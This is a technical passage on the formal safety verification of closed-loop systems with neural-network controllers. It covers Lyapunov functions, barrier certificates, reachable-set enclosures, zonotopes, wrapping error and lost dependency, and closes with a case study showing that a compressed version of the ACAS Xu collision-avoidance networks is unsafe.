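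*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* uses the term "certified region of attraction" for the set of initial states whose enclosures stay safe for K steps and end in a goal set. The term can be misleading, because this finite-horizon reach-avoid claim does not imply that trajectories converge to an equilibrium or remain in the goal set.

### Lyapunov functions

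To prove that a set is invariant without computing reachable sets, an analyst can find a function of the state whose value cannot rise past some threshold as the system runs. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory, so trajectories cannot leave the set of states where V(x) is below a threshold ρ.

For the loop with two variables, V(x) = x₁² + 8x₂² is such a function. In one step it falls by

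V(x(t)) − V(x(t+1)) = 0.75x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 0.75(x₁ − 4x₂/3)² + (2/3)x₂²,

with x₁ and x₂ taken at step t. This is positive unless both variables are zero. From (0, 1), the value of V starts at 8 and continues with 6, 4.5 and 2.375. Since x₁² can never exceed V, the trajectory satisfies |x₁| ≤ √8, about 2.83, for all time. This proves safety for the region |x₁| ≤ 3 but not for |x₁| ≤ 2.5, although the true peak is only 2. A different function might give a tighter bound.

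With a trained network in the loop, the decrease condition becomes an inequality that contains the network itself. Li and colleagues explain how to check it with the verifier α,β-CROWN, which proves inequalities over a box B of inputs. Requiring V to decrease everywhere in the box would be too strict, because trajectories from its corners may leave it. They instead check that every state x in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

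- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the set in question; or
- the next state x⁺ is in B and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

The check must require x⁺ to be in B because V might also take small values outside B, where the verifier has checked nothing. If the check succeeds, every state in B with V(x) < ρ has a successor in B with V(x⁺) < ρ, so the set of such states is invariant.

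Disturbances can make V rise again near the equilibrium. Li and colleagues allow for this with the weaker condition V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance w and never exceeds v. If V(x) ≤ ρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + v, which is at most ρ whenever v/κ ≤ ρ. For the scalar loop, V(x) = |x| and ψ(w) = |w| satisfy the condition with κ = 0.5 and v = 0.1, so v/κ = 0.2, which is the radius that the reachable sets approach.

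In continuous time, the verification leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and also checks that the plant's motion points inwards wherever the set meets the edge of the box. This proves that trajectories enter the neighbourhood and stay there. Safety does not require convergence to the equilibrium itself, and the proof does not establish it.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate, which Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced in 2004, drops the equilibrium and the steady decrease. It is a function B of the state that separates the initial set from the unsafe set. In its basic discrete-time form, as Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, define it, there are numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that

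- B(x) ≤ γ for every initial state;
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ δ, then B(x⁺) ≤ δ for every permitted disturbance.

The set where B(x) ≤ δ contains the initial set, is invariant and contains no unsafe state, so the induction argument applies. The function x₁² + 8x₂² from above is also a barrier certificate for the initial state (0, 1) and the unsafe set |x₁| > 3, with γ = δ = 8 and η = 9. The system x(t+1) = −x(t) has the barrier certificate B(x) = |x|, but it has no Lyapunov function that strictly decreases along trajectories, because the trajectories do not converge.

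The continuous-time condition that Li and colleagues use has the opposite sign. Their function h is at least zero in the set that trajectories must stay in, and its rate of change along trajectories must be at least −αh for some positive α. h can therefore fall no faster than an exponential decay, so it never crosses zero.

Barrier certificates can also use conditions that span several steps. This approach is based on k-induction, a technique from hardware and software verification (*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, 2025). *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets B rise by up to ε in a single step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than at the start. B must be below 0 on the initial set and above (k − 1)ε on the unsafe set, so even k − 1 increases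 in a row cannot carry a trajectory into the unsafe set. The k-step condition has to hold for every state with B(x) ≤ 0, including states that no trajectory from the initial set visits, because the argument restarts from the whole set, as it does with enclosures.

### What each route costs

In reachability analysis, the analyst supplies the plant, the network and the initial set, and the tool computes forwards without a guess. Longer horizons take more computation, errors can build up from step to step, and a start outside the initial set requires a new computation. The result covers only the chosen horizon unless the enclosures return to an earlier enclosure as described above.

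A certificate covers unlimited time and every initial state in its invariant set, but it requires finding a suitable function and checking it over a whole region of states. Alavi and colleagues restate a theorem that a loop is safe for all time, under every disturbance sequence, if and only if a barrier certificate exists. Even when one exists, it may be hard to find. For any safe loop, the function that equals 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else satisfies the definition, but writing it down requires the exact reachable sets.

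Many groups therefore train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Wooding and colleagues describe a procedure in which a learner fits a candidate to sampled states and a verifier searches the entire state space for violations. The learner adds any violation to its training data and tries again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violation. If someone stops it before then, whether the system is safe remains unknown. Li and colleagues add that this procedure often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, they trained directly on the verifier's bounds and got a model that was five times faster to verify.

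Another approach uses optimisation to search for a Lyapunov function within a fixed family of functions. Detailleur and colleagues do this for plants whose equations are polynomials, and they describe the network by polynomial inequalities. These inequalities can describe a ReLU exactly, but not tanh. One simple description of tanh allows any output between 0 and 1 for an input of 1, where the true value is about 0.76. The Lyapunov function must then decrease even for outputs the network never produces, so the search can fail on a stable loop. They propose replacement activations that resemble tanh and have an exact description. Even so, they note that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even with a single neuron, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

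Checking also takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. When the bounds on a box are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits it into smaller boxes. Halving the range of every variable once gives 4 boxes for a system with two variables and 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve. Halving them all again gives nearly 17 million for the quadrotor. The verifier selects which ranges to split and processes tens of thousands of boxes in parallel, so it can handle more variables before the number of boxes becomes unmanageable, but there is still a limit.

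Special structure can avoid this growth. Alavi and colleagues study monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or disturbance never lowers any variable of the next state. They also assume that an unsafe state stays unsafe when any of its variables increases. Every safe system that meets these conditions has a monotone certificate, and checking it requires tests at the boundaries of finitely many cells. They certified an oscillator network with 13,659 states and a traffic network with 1,000. The scalar loop is monotone with factor 0.5 but not with factor −0.5. Training a controller does not guarantee that its loop is monotone, so the loop may first have to be embedded in a larger monotone system.

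## Enclosing the reachable set from outside

To check a safety claim directly, an analyst would compute every reachable set R(t) and compare it with the safe region. With an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it ever enters a given target set. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this with two-counter machines, which are simple programs that store a line number and two whole-number counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or jumps to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops by reaching its last line. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that takes the three stored numbers as input and outputs their values after one instruction. The plant uses this output as the next state, so the closed loop runs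 the program and reaches the target set exactly when the program reaches its last line. The proof needs only six hidden layers and a single initial state.

Every safe loop still has a barrier certificate, but no general procedure is sure to find and confirm it.

Computing the reachable set for a fixed number of steps is easier in principle. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a set described by finitely many linear inequalities) to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant is linear and has no disturbance, a computer can therefore list the polyhedra that make up the exact reachable set. But each of the network's many linear regions may produce a separate polyhedron, and the next step starts from all of them. Katz and colleagues showed that even for a single pass through a ReLU network, deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given output set is NP-complete. With a nonlinear plant or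 a sigmoid network, the reachable set usually has curved edges, which no finite list of polyhedra can describe exactly.

### Why an enclosure is enough

Verification tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. For a set E of states, let Post(E) be the set of all their possible successors:

Post(E) = { f(x, N(x), w) : x in E, w in W }.

Suppose a tool computes sets E(0), E(1), …, E(T) that satisfy two conditions:

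- X₀ ⊆ E(0);
- Post(E(t)) ⊆ E(t+1) for every t from 0 to T − 1.

Then R(t) ⊆ E(t) at every step up to T. The proof is by induction:

1. At step 0, R(0) = X₀, which lies in E(0).
2. Suppose R(t) lies in E(t), and take any state y in R(t+1). By the definition of the reachable set, y = f(x, N(x), w) for some x in R(t) and some w in W.
3. This x also lies in E(t), so y lies in Post(E(t)), and therefore in E(t+1).
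4. Since y could be any state in R(t+1), the whole of R(t+1) lies in E(t+1).

If every E(t) also lies in the safe region S, then so does every R(t), and the loop is safe up to the horizon.

The proof does not require the sets to be tight or to have any particular shape. A tool can change the shape from one step to the next and enlarge a set to cover rounding errors. For example, in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, Kühn (1998) encloses a nonlinear map by applying a linear approximation to the current set, then adding a box large enough to cover both the approximation error and the rounding. In continuous time, the tool must also enclose the states between the grid times.

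An enclosure that stays inside the safe region proves the system safe, but one that leaves it is inconclusive unless a real trajectory is known to leave too. In the scalar loop, the true radius follows r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + 0.1. A coarse method might use e(t+1) = 0.9e(t) + 0.3 instead, which is sound because e(t) is never smaller than r(t). Starting from 1, e(t) grows to 1.2 and then 1.38, which is outside the safe region [−1.2, 1.2], although the loop is safe for all time. The coarse method adds the states between 1.2 and 1.38, which no trajectory visits.

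### Inner approximations and sampled trajectories

An inner approximation is a computed set that lies inside the reachable set. Each state in it is reached by some trajectory, so if it contains an unsafe state, the system is unsafe. If it contains none, a trajectory might still reach an unsafe state that the approximation leaves out. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) lists disproving safety properties as one use of such sets.

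A sampled trajectory, if computed exactly, is an inner approximation with one state at each time.

| Computed set | It stays in the safe region | It touches the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| enclosure | safety proved | inconclusive |
| inner approximation | inconclusive | violation proved |
| sampled trajectories | inconclusive | violation proved, if rounding errors cannot explain it |

The true reachable set lies between an inner approximation and an enclosure, so computing both shows how loose the enclosure can be. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) reports that practitioners use enclosures more often than inner approximations.

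### Set shapes

A computer needs a finite description of each set, and the shape it uses determines which information about the states it keeps. A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable but discards every relation between variables. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and range from −1 to 1, the true set is a diagonal line segment, but its box is a full square. Boxes require little computation, and Jafarpour and colleagues used them on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

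A polytope is a bounded convex set with finitely many flat faces. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) It can be described by its inequalities or by its corners, and these descriptions can differ greatly in size. For example, a box in twelve dimensions has 24 inequalities but 4,096 corners.

A zonotope consists of a centre c and vectors g₁, …, g_p, called generators. It contains all points

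c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, with every α_i in [−1, 1].

A linear plant with a disturbance needs two operations at each step, and both are exact for zonotopes. The first is applying a matrix, which multiplies the centre and each generator by that matrix. The second is adding two zonotopes, which means forming every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. This is done by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. But zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, so a triangle is not a zonotope, and the convex hull of two zonotopes (the smallest convex set containing both) generally isn't either. Some methods use such hulls to cover the motion between grid times, so *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) encloses the hull in a larger zonotope.

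Constrained zonotopes add linear equations that the coefficients α_i must satisfy, which lets them represent every convex polytope. Star sets have the same form, a centre plus weighted vectors, but permit any condition on the coefficients. A star set is convex if these conditions are linear, but may not be otherwise.

Polynomial zonotopes multiply the generators by products of powers of the coefficients. For example, if x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₂ = x₁², a polynomial zonotope represents the curve exactly as the points (α, α²), whereas the smallest box around it has area 2.

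A Taylor model describes a function by a polynomial and an interval that bounds the error. For |x₃| ≤ 0.5, for example, the sine in the TORA plant satisfies

sin(x₃) = x₃ − x₃³/6 + e, with |e| ≤ 0.0003.

In reachability analysis, the polynomial describes how the current state depends on the initial state. Althoff and colleagues note that Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can represent the same sets.

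Althoff and colleagues also compare the operations under which each kind of shape is closed, meaning that the exact result has the same kind of shape:

| Shape | Linear map | Sum | Quadratic map | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| polytope, stored as inequalities | yes | yes, at exponential cost | no | yes | no |
| zonotope | yes | yes | no | no | no |
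| constrained zonotope | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| polynomial zonotope | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| general star set | yes | yes | yes, but no direct formula | yes, but no direct formula | yes, but no direct formula |

Intersection and union matter because of the ReLU. For z between −1 and 1, the points (z, ReLU(z)) form a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). An exact method cuts the input set at z = 0, handles each half separately and takes the union of the results. The smallest convex set that contains the line is the triangle with those three corners, which has area 0.5. The parallelogram with corners (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) is a zonotope that also contains the line, and it has area 1. The smallest box that contains it has area 2.

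*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) gives an exact and an approximate method. The exact method keeps a list of constrained zonotopes, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and layers. The approximate method uses the triangle and keeps one set, but at each step, every neuron that needs a triangle adds four coefficients and three equations to the set's description.

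A single hybrid zonotope can describe the whole list. Besides the ordinary coefficients, it has binary ones that can only be −1 or 1. With n_b binary coefficients, it is a union of up to 2^(n_b) constrained zonotopes, so it can represent the bent line exactly. Zhang and Xu prove in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* that if the initial set is a hybrid zonotope, the reachable sets of a linear plant with a ReLU controller and no disturbance are exactly hybrid zonotopes too. Under these conditions, the loop avoids the unsafe set if and only if their safety test succeeds at every step.

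This exactness takes a lot of computation. Each test is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only discrete values, and such problems are NP-hard in general. In the worst case, the number of binary coefficients grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhang and Xu can reduce this number by letting some of the coefficients take any value from −1 to 1. Relaxing all of them gives the convex hull of the exact set, which for the bent line is the triangle. The test then still proves safety if it succeeds, but is inconclusive if it fails.

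The tools in the yearly competition use different shapes to enclose the reachable set. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models for the plant, JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and immrax uses boxes and polytopes.

### Wrapping error

A shape that doesn't fit the true set adds some excess whenever a method uses it. In a feedback loop this excess becomes part of the next step's input, and the next step can enlarge it. The result is called wrapping error. A loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.8 shows how severe it can be:

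x₁(t+1) = 0.566x₁(t) − 0.566x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.566x₁(t) + 0.566x₂(t),

where 0.566 is 0.8/√2, rounded. The initial set is the square [−1, 1]². After one step, the true reachable set is a smaller square standing on one corner. Its corners lie on the axes, 0.8 · √2 ≈ 1.131 from the centre. The smallest box around it has half-width 1.131 and twice its area. The corner of this box at (1.131, 1.131) is not a reachable state, but a method that continues from the box has to follow it, and one step later it has moved to (0, 1.28).

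Re-boxing at every step therefore multiplies the half-width by 1.131 each time, although the loop itself shrinks every set:

| Step | Half-width of the smallest box around the true set | Half-width with re-boxing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.131 | 1.131 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 1.638 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 2.68 |

After eight steps, the rotations add up to a full turn, so the true set is again an upright square, with half-width 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168. The re-boxed set is 16 times as wide. If the safe region requires |x₁| and |x₂| to stay below 1.2, the loop is always safe, but the re-boxed enclosure leaves the region at step two. Kühn, who uses the same 45-degree rotation without the shrinking, notes that this growth can be completely unrelated to the stability of the system.

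Shorter time steps make the final box larger. If each step is split into two, with half the rotation and the matching share of the shrinking in each, re-boxing after every half-step gives a half-width of about 12 at the end of the full turn. As the steps get shorter, the half-width approaches 0.168 · e^(2π), or about 90. Splitting the initial square into a 10 by 10 grid and re-boxing each smaller square separately reduces the half-width to 0.42, but the same grid in twelve dimensions would have a trillion boxes.

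Zonotopes avoid the problem in this loop. The initial square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each step multiplies both by the loop's matrix, and after eight steps they are (0.168, 0) and (0, 0.168), which give the exact reachable set. Polytopes, star sets and the polynomial part of a Taylor model are exact here too. An ellipse would add excess only once, when a circle of radius √2 is drawn around the initial square. That circle stays a circle and ends with radius 0.237. But the sum of two ellipses is generally not an ellipse, so adding a disturbance at each step would bring new excess.

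Disturbances also increase the computation that zonotopes require. Suppose each step adds a disturbance of up to 0.1 to each variable. The exact set after eight steps has half-width 0.66, while re-boxing gives 3.97. The zonotope is still exact, but it gains two generators per step, reaching 18 after eight steps and 2,002 after a thousand. Each step multiplies every existing generator, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps.

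For linear plants with constant coefficients, Althoff and colleagues describe a way to avoid this. The method keeps the initial set and the newest disturbance as separate sets, multiplies each by the matrix once per step, and adds the disturbance's successive images to a running total, which it never multiplies. In the rotating loop, boxing each image just before adding it still gives the exact half-width of 0.66, because no later rotation acts on the box.

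This relies on the effects of the initial state and the disturbances being additive, which they generally aren't with a trained network in the loop. A method that encloses the reachable set of such a loop with zonotopes also has to add generators for the errors in approximating the network and the plant. The number of generators can grow even faster when the plant model is uncertain. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) represents the unknown plant by a set of possible matrices, which has κ generators of its own. Multiplying this set by a zonotope with n generators gives n + κ + κn generators. With κ = 4, ten generators become 54 after one step and 274 after two.

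Tools therefore regularly replace the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators, and each replacement brings back some wrapping error. Kühn shows that the choice of generators to merge matters greatly. He divides them into m groups, each with as many generators as there are state variables, and merges a group by enclosing it in a box. With two groups, always merging the smaller one makes the excess grow exponentially, because each group is merged about every second step. Kühn's method instead keeps the groups in order of size and merges the small ones often and the large ones rarely. For loops whose repeated linear maps stay bounded, he proves that the excess after n steps is at most of order exp(c·n^(1/m)) for some constant c. Computing time and memory grow in proportion to m, and he considers values of m between 3 and 15 typical.

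Taylor models wrap less than boxes because only their error interval is a box. This interval is often small at first, but later steps can rotate and enlarge it like any other box. Hybrid zonotopes add no wrapping error as long as the method keeps every binary coefficient, but keeping them all makes the description larger. Wrapping also affects inner approximations, as *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* notes. The accumulated errors make the computed inner set too small, so it may miss a real violation.

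## Why verifying the network alone does not verify the loop

To enclose the successors of a set E, a method has to bound the controller network's outputs on E. Many tools can do this, but they only prove properties of the network's outputs for a given region of inputs and don't model the effect of those outputs on the rest of the loop. Such a proof can be correct even though the loop is unsafe.

### The isolated claim and the closed-loop claim

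An isolated claim has the form

N(x) is in Y for every x in D,

where D is a fixed region of inputs and Y is a set of permitted outputs. For an image classifier, D may contain all pictures that differ slightly from a given one, and Y all outputs that assign the same label. The closed-loop safety claim is that R(t) ⊆ S for every t from 0 to T.

Akinwande and colleagues call verification of the network alone "open-loop" verification. Sasaki and colleagues describe their competition for closed-loop verification as complementary to VNN-COMP, which covers open-loop specifications.

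An analyst verifying the network alone chooses the input region D before the analysis starts. In the loop, the network's inputs at step t are the states in R(t), which depend on its earlier outputs. In the scalar example, the input region is [−1, 1] at the start, [−0.6, 0.6] one step later and [−0.4, 0.4] after that. The analyst could choose D large enough to contain every state the system might visit, but showing that trajectories stay in D is itself a closed-loop safety problem. A larger region also loosens the bounds that tools compute for the network, as Everett and colleagues point out.

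Safety also concerns states, while Y contains outputs. Consider the output u = 0.7 in the scalar plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t). From x = −1 it leads to about −0.5, which is safe. From x = 1 it leads to about 1.9, far outside the safe region [−1.2, 1.2]. The next state is safe under every disturbance exactly when

−1.1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1.1 − 1.2x.

At x = 1 this inequality permits outputs from −2.3 to −0.1, and at x = −1 it permits outputs from 0.1 to 2.3. The two ranges do not overlap, so no fixed set Y can express the requirement. Some network verifiers accept conditions that link outputs to inputs, and they could check the inequality for every x in the safe region. A successful check would prove safety for all time, because it would show that the safe region is invariant. But the inequality contains the plant's factor of 1.2 and the disturbance bound, so the tool would be verifying one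 step of the loop.

An error in the network's output bounds affects only one verdict when the network is analyzed alone, but in a loop it carries over into the next step. Suppose a tool describes the scalar controller as −0.7x with a margin of 0.05 on either side. The computed radius then follows r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + 0.15 and tends to 0.3, while the true radius tends to 0.2. The excess stays small because the loop is contracting. If the computed radius instead grew by 10% per step, the same margin would add about 2.9 to it over 20 steps.

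Finally, a claim about T steps involves the network T times. Akinwande and colleagues write the loop as a graph in which T copies of the controller alternate with T copies of the plant, and the inputs are the initial state and the T disturbances. Dutta and colleagues tested a 300-neuron controller for the TORA cart over 20 control periods, which unrolls to 6,000 neurons. The copies share the same weights but receive different inputs, so a ReLU neuron may be active at one step and inactive at the next, and a verifier has to consider each occurrence separately. Because the graph includes the plant, the closed-loop claim becomes an isolated claim about the whole graph, and verifiers can still apply techniques for networks to it.

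### Lost dependency

The simplest way to use an isolated analysis in a loop is to compute the network's output range on the current set E and let the plant receive any input from that range:

E(t+1) = { f(x, u, w) : x in E(t), u in N(E(t)), w in W }.

This is sound, because the pairs considered include every state x with its true input N(x). But the method also pairs each state with inputs that the network would produce only in other states. The resulting excess is called lost dependency, and it arises whenever an analysis lets two quantities that vary together vary separately.

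In the scalar example, the controller's output range on [−1, 1] is exactly [−0.7, 0.7], so no network verifier could give a tighter range. If u can take any value in this range regardless of x, the largest next state is 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.0. In general, the computed radius follows r(t+1) = 1.9r(t) + 0.1, while the true radius follows r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + 0.1.

| Step | True radius | Radius with u free in its exact range | True radius with the controller off (u = 0) |
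|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7.51 | 2.09 |

The computed enclosure leaves the safe region at the first step, although the loop is safe for all time. It is also larger than the reachable set of the same plant with no controller. Reaching the state 2.0 would require x = 1 and u = 0.7 at the same step, but the network outputs 0.7 only at x = −1. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as treating the controller as an adversary. Everett and colleagues also reject it as too conservative, because a controller would rarely apply both of its extreme outputs in every state.

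This excess arises in the set of pairs (x, u). The true pairs form a line segment from (−1, 0.7) to (1, −0.7), but the method replaces the segment with the rectangle around it. The set of states contributes no wrapping error, because an interval describes every reachable set of this loop exactly.

The same thing happens in ordinary interval arithmetic, without any network. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate it with the function (x₁ + x₂)², where both variables range from −1 to 1. Substituting these intervals for the variables gives the exact range [0, 4]. Substituting them into the expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + [0, 1] = [−2, 4], because the calculation treats the three terms as if they varied independently, although they share the same variables.

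For a plant x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t) with the controller u = −kx, each step multiplies the true radius by |a − k| before the disturbance is added. With u free, the factor is |a| + |k|. The free-input method can therefore show that the set shrinks only if |a| is below 1, which means the plant is already stable without the controller. If a = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the true factor is 0.3 and the computed one is 0.7, so the enclosure is larger than necessary but still bounded, and a proof may succeed. If the plant is unstable without the controller, as in the scalar example, the method cannot show that the controller stabilises it, however accurate the output range is.

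Dutta and colleagues found the same problem in practice. As a comparison for their own method, they used Sherlock to compute the network's output range and passed only that range to Flow*. For the TORA cart, they started from a box only 0.01 wide in each of the four state variables, but after two control periods the enclosure had grown too large for the computation to continue. When they instead passed on a polynomial approximation of the network, the computation ran for more than 20 periods. Passing only the output range worked on none of the benchmarks in their paper. They attribute this failure to the wrapping effect, which is consistent with picturing a box drawn around the pairs of states and inputs.

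### A loop with two state variables

Jafarpour and colleagues give a small example in which the dependency can be lost completely, lost in part or kept. The plant runs in continuous time and has no disturbance:

x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u.

The system is stable even with u = 0. The controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂ makes it converge faster, with the slowest part of the motion decaying like e^(−3t) instead of e^(−t). The controller is linear, so its output range on any box is easy to compute exactly.

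The task is to find invariant boxes |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂. In continuous time, a box is invariant if the motion never points outwards on any face. On the face x₁ = ξ₁, the worst case is x₂ = ξ₂, where x₁′ = −2ξ₁ + ξ₂. This is at most zero if ξ₁/ξ₂ ≥ 1/2. This condition does not contain the input u, so it is the same however one treats the controller.

The treatment matters on the face x₂ = ξ₂, where x₂′ must not be positive.

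The input-output view uses only the output range on the whole box, from −3(ξ₁ + ξ₂) to 3(ξ₁ + ξ₂). The largest value of x₂′ is then ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ + 3ξ₁ + 3ξ₂ = 4ξ₁ + ξ₂. This is positive for every box, so no box can be shown to be invariant using this view.

Jafarpour and colleagues compute the controller's output range separately for each face, which they call the interconnection-based approach. On this face x₂ is fixed at ξ₂, so the controller's second term is −3ξ₂ and only the first term can vary. Then x₂′ is at most ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ + 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂ = 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, which is at most zero if ξ₁/ξ₂ ≤ 5/4. The bound still loses some dependency, because it takes x₁ = ξ₁ in the plant and x₁ = −ξ₁ in the controller.

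Their interaction-based approach first substitutes the controller into the plant. The terms x₁ and −3x₁ combine to −2x₁, so x₂′ = −2x₁ − 5x₂. On the face, x₂′ is at most 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, so the condition becomes ξ₁/ξ₂ ≤ 5/2. This calculation loses no dependency, so the boxes that satisfy the condition are all the invariant boxes centred on zero.

| View of the controller | Largest x₂′ on the face x₂ = ξ₂ | Ratios ξ₁/ξ₂ certified |
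|---|---|---|
| output range on the whole box | 4ξ₁ + ξ₂ | none |
| output range on each face | 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | 1/2 to 5/4 |
| controller substituted into the plant | 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | 1/2 to 5/2 |

Suppose the initial set is the box |x₁| ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 1, whose ratio is 2. Substitution proves that every trajectory stays in this box. The face-by-face method, which uses output ranges on each face, needs a larger box. The smallest one it can certify that contains the initial set has |x₂| ≤ 1.6, so the proof succeeds only if the safe region extends that far. The input-output view gives no bound that holds for all time. With the controller switched off, the invariant boxes are those with ratios from 1/2 to 2. The face-by-face method therefore certifies fewer boxes for the controlled plant than are invariant for the uncontrolled one, even though the controller makes more boxes invariant.

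In this example, substitution takes one line of algebra, but a trained network requires another way to keep the connection between x and u.

### Insensitive networks in unsafe loops

Analyses of a network in isolation most often examine robustness, which means that a small change to the input changes the output only slightly. This is a sensible requirement for a controller too, since Jafarpour and colleagues warn that learned models can react strongly to small input disturbances and that the effects can accumulate in feedback. But robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the loop to be safe.

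If we replace the scalar controller u = −0.7x with u = −0.1x, the new controller is seven times as robust by the usual measure, since an input error of 0.1 changes its output by 0.01 instead of 0.07. But the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + w(t). Starting from x = 1 with no disturbance, the state is 1.1 after one step and 1.21 after two, which is outside the safe region. The most robust controller possible always outputs zero, and with it the state reaches 1.44 after two steps.

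For controllers of the form u = −kx with |w| ≤ 0.1, the loop is safe for all time exactly when k is between about 0.28 and 2.12. With a smaller k, the controller reacts too weakly to hold the unstable plant, and with a larger k it overshoots. A sensor error of up to 0.05 narrows the range to about 0.30 to 2.03. An upper limit on the network's sensitivity can therefore help rule out overshoot, but this plant also needs a lower limit, which a robustness requirement does not provide.

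A loop can also be safe when its network fails an isolated check. Suppose the original controller pushed in the wrong direction whenever |x| exceeded 1.1. It would fail a check that u opposes x throughout the safe region. But the loop would still be safe, because trajectories from the initial set [−1, 1] never leave that set and so never reach the states where the controller is wrong.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

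Aircraft collision avoidance is a larger example in which a network has been analysed both ways. ACAS Xu, a relative of the climb-and-descend system behind the VerticalCAS benchmark, is designed for unmanned aircraft and issues horizontal turn advisories. Its logic was originally a large table. Engineers proposed replacing an early version of the table with 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, which shrinks the data by a factor of about 1,000. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

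Networks that encode collision avoidance advisories became a standard test for network verifiers. Dutta and colleagues mention that Katz and colleagues applied their verifier for ReLU networks to one. Most such work proves isolated properties. For example, property φ₃ requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. This property concerns a single run of one network, so it does not cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or which advisories follow.

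Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, ideal turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. A near mid-air collision occurs if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

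Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. It changes the system so that the network receives a rounded state. The rounded states form a finite grid, so the method can simply run the network on each one that matters, whatever the network's size.
2. It divides all collision states into pieces. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 pieces.
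3. For each piece, it computes the states one second earlier. This step is exact, because the aircraft's motion during a single advisory follows linear equations.
4. It keeps only those earlier states in which the network would have issued the advisory in question, and then goes back another second.
5. It stops when no earlier states remain, or when it finds one that lies outside the system's range and so could be the start of an encounter.

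The search found collisions within a minute. Since rounding changes the system, Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and exact states, and the aircraft still collided.

A property like φ₃ requires only that the system command a turn. In one encounter, the system does so as soon as the fast intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back, causing a collision.

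A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and its relative bearing, which is a network input, jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A robustness check would probably miss it, because such a check compares only inputs that are close together, and these lie at opposite ends of the permitted range even though the physical situations are almost identical.

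Random simulation seldom finds these failures. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters spread over all operating conditions. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the aircraft approached each other vertically. The own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any simulated collision, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

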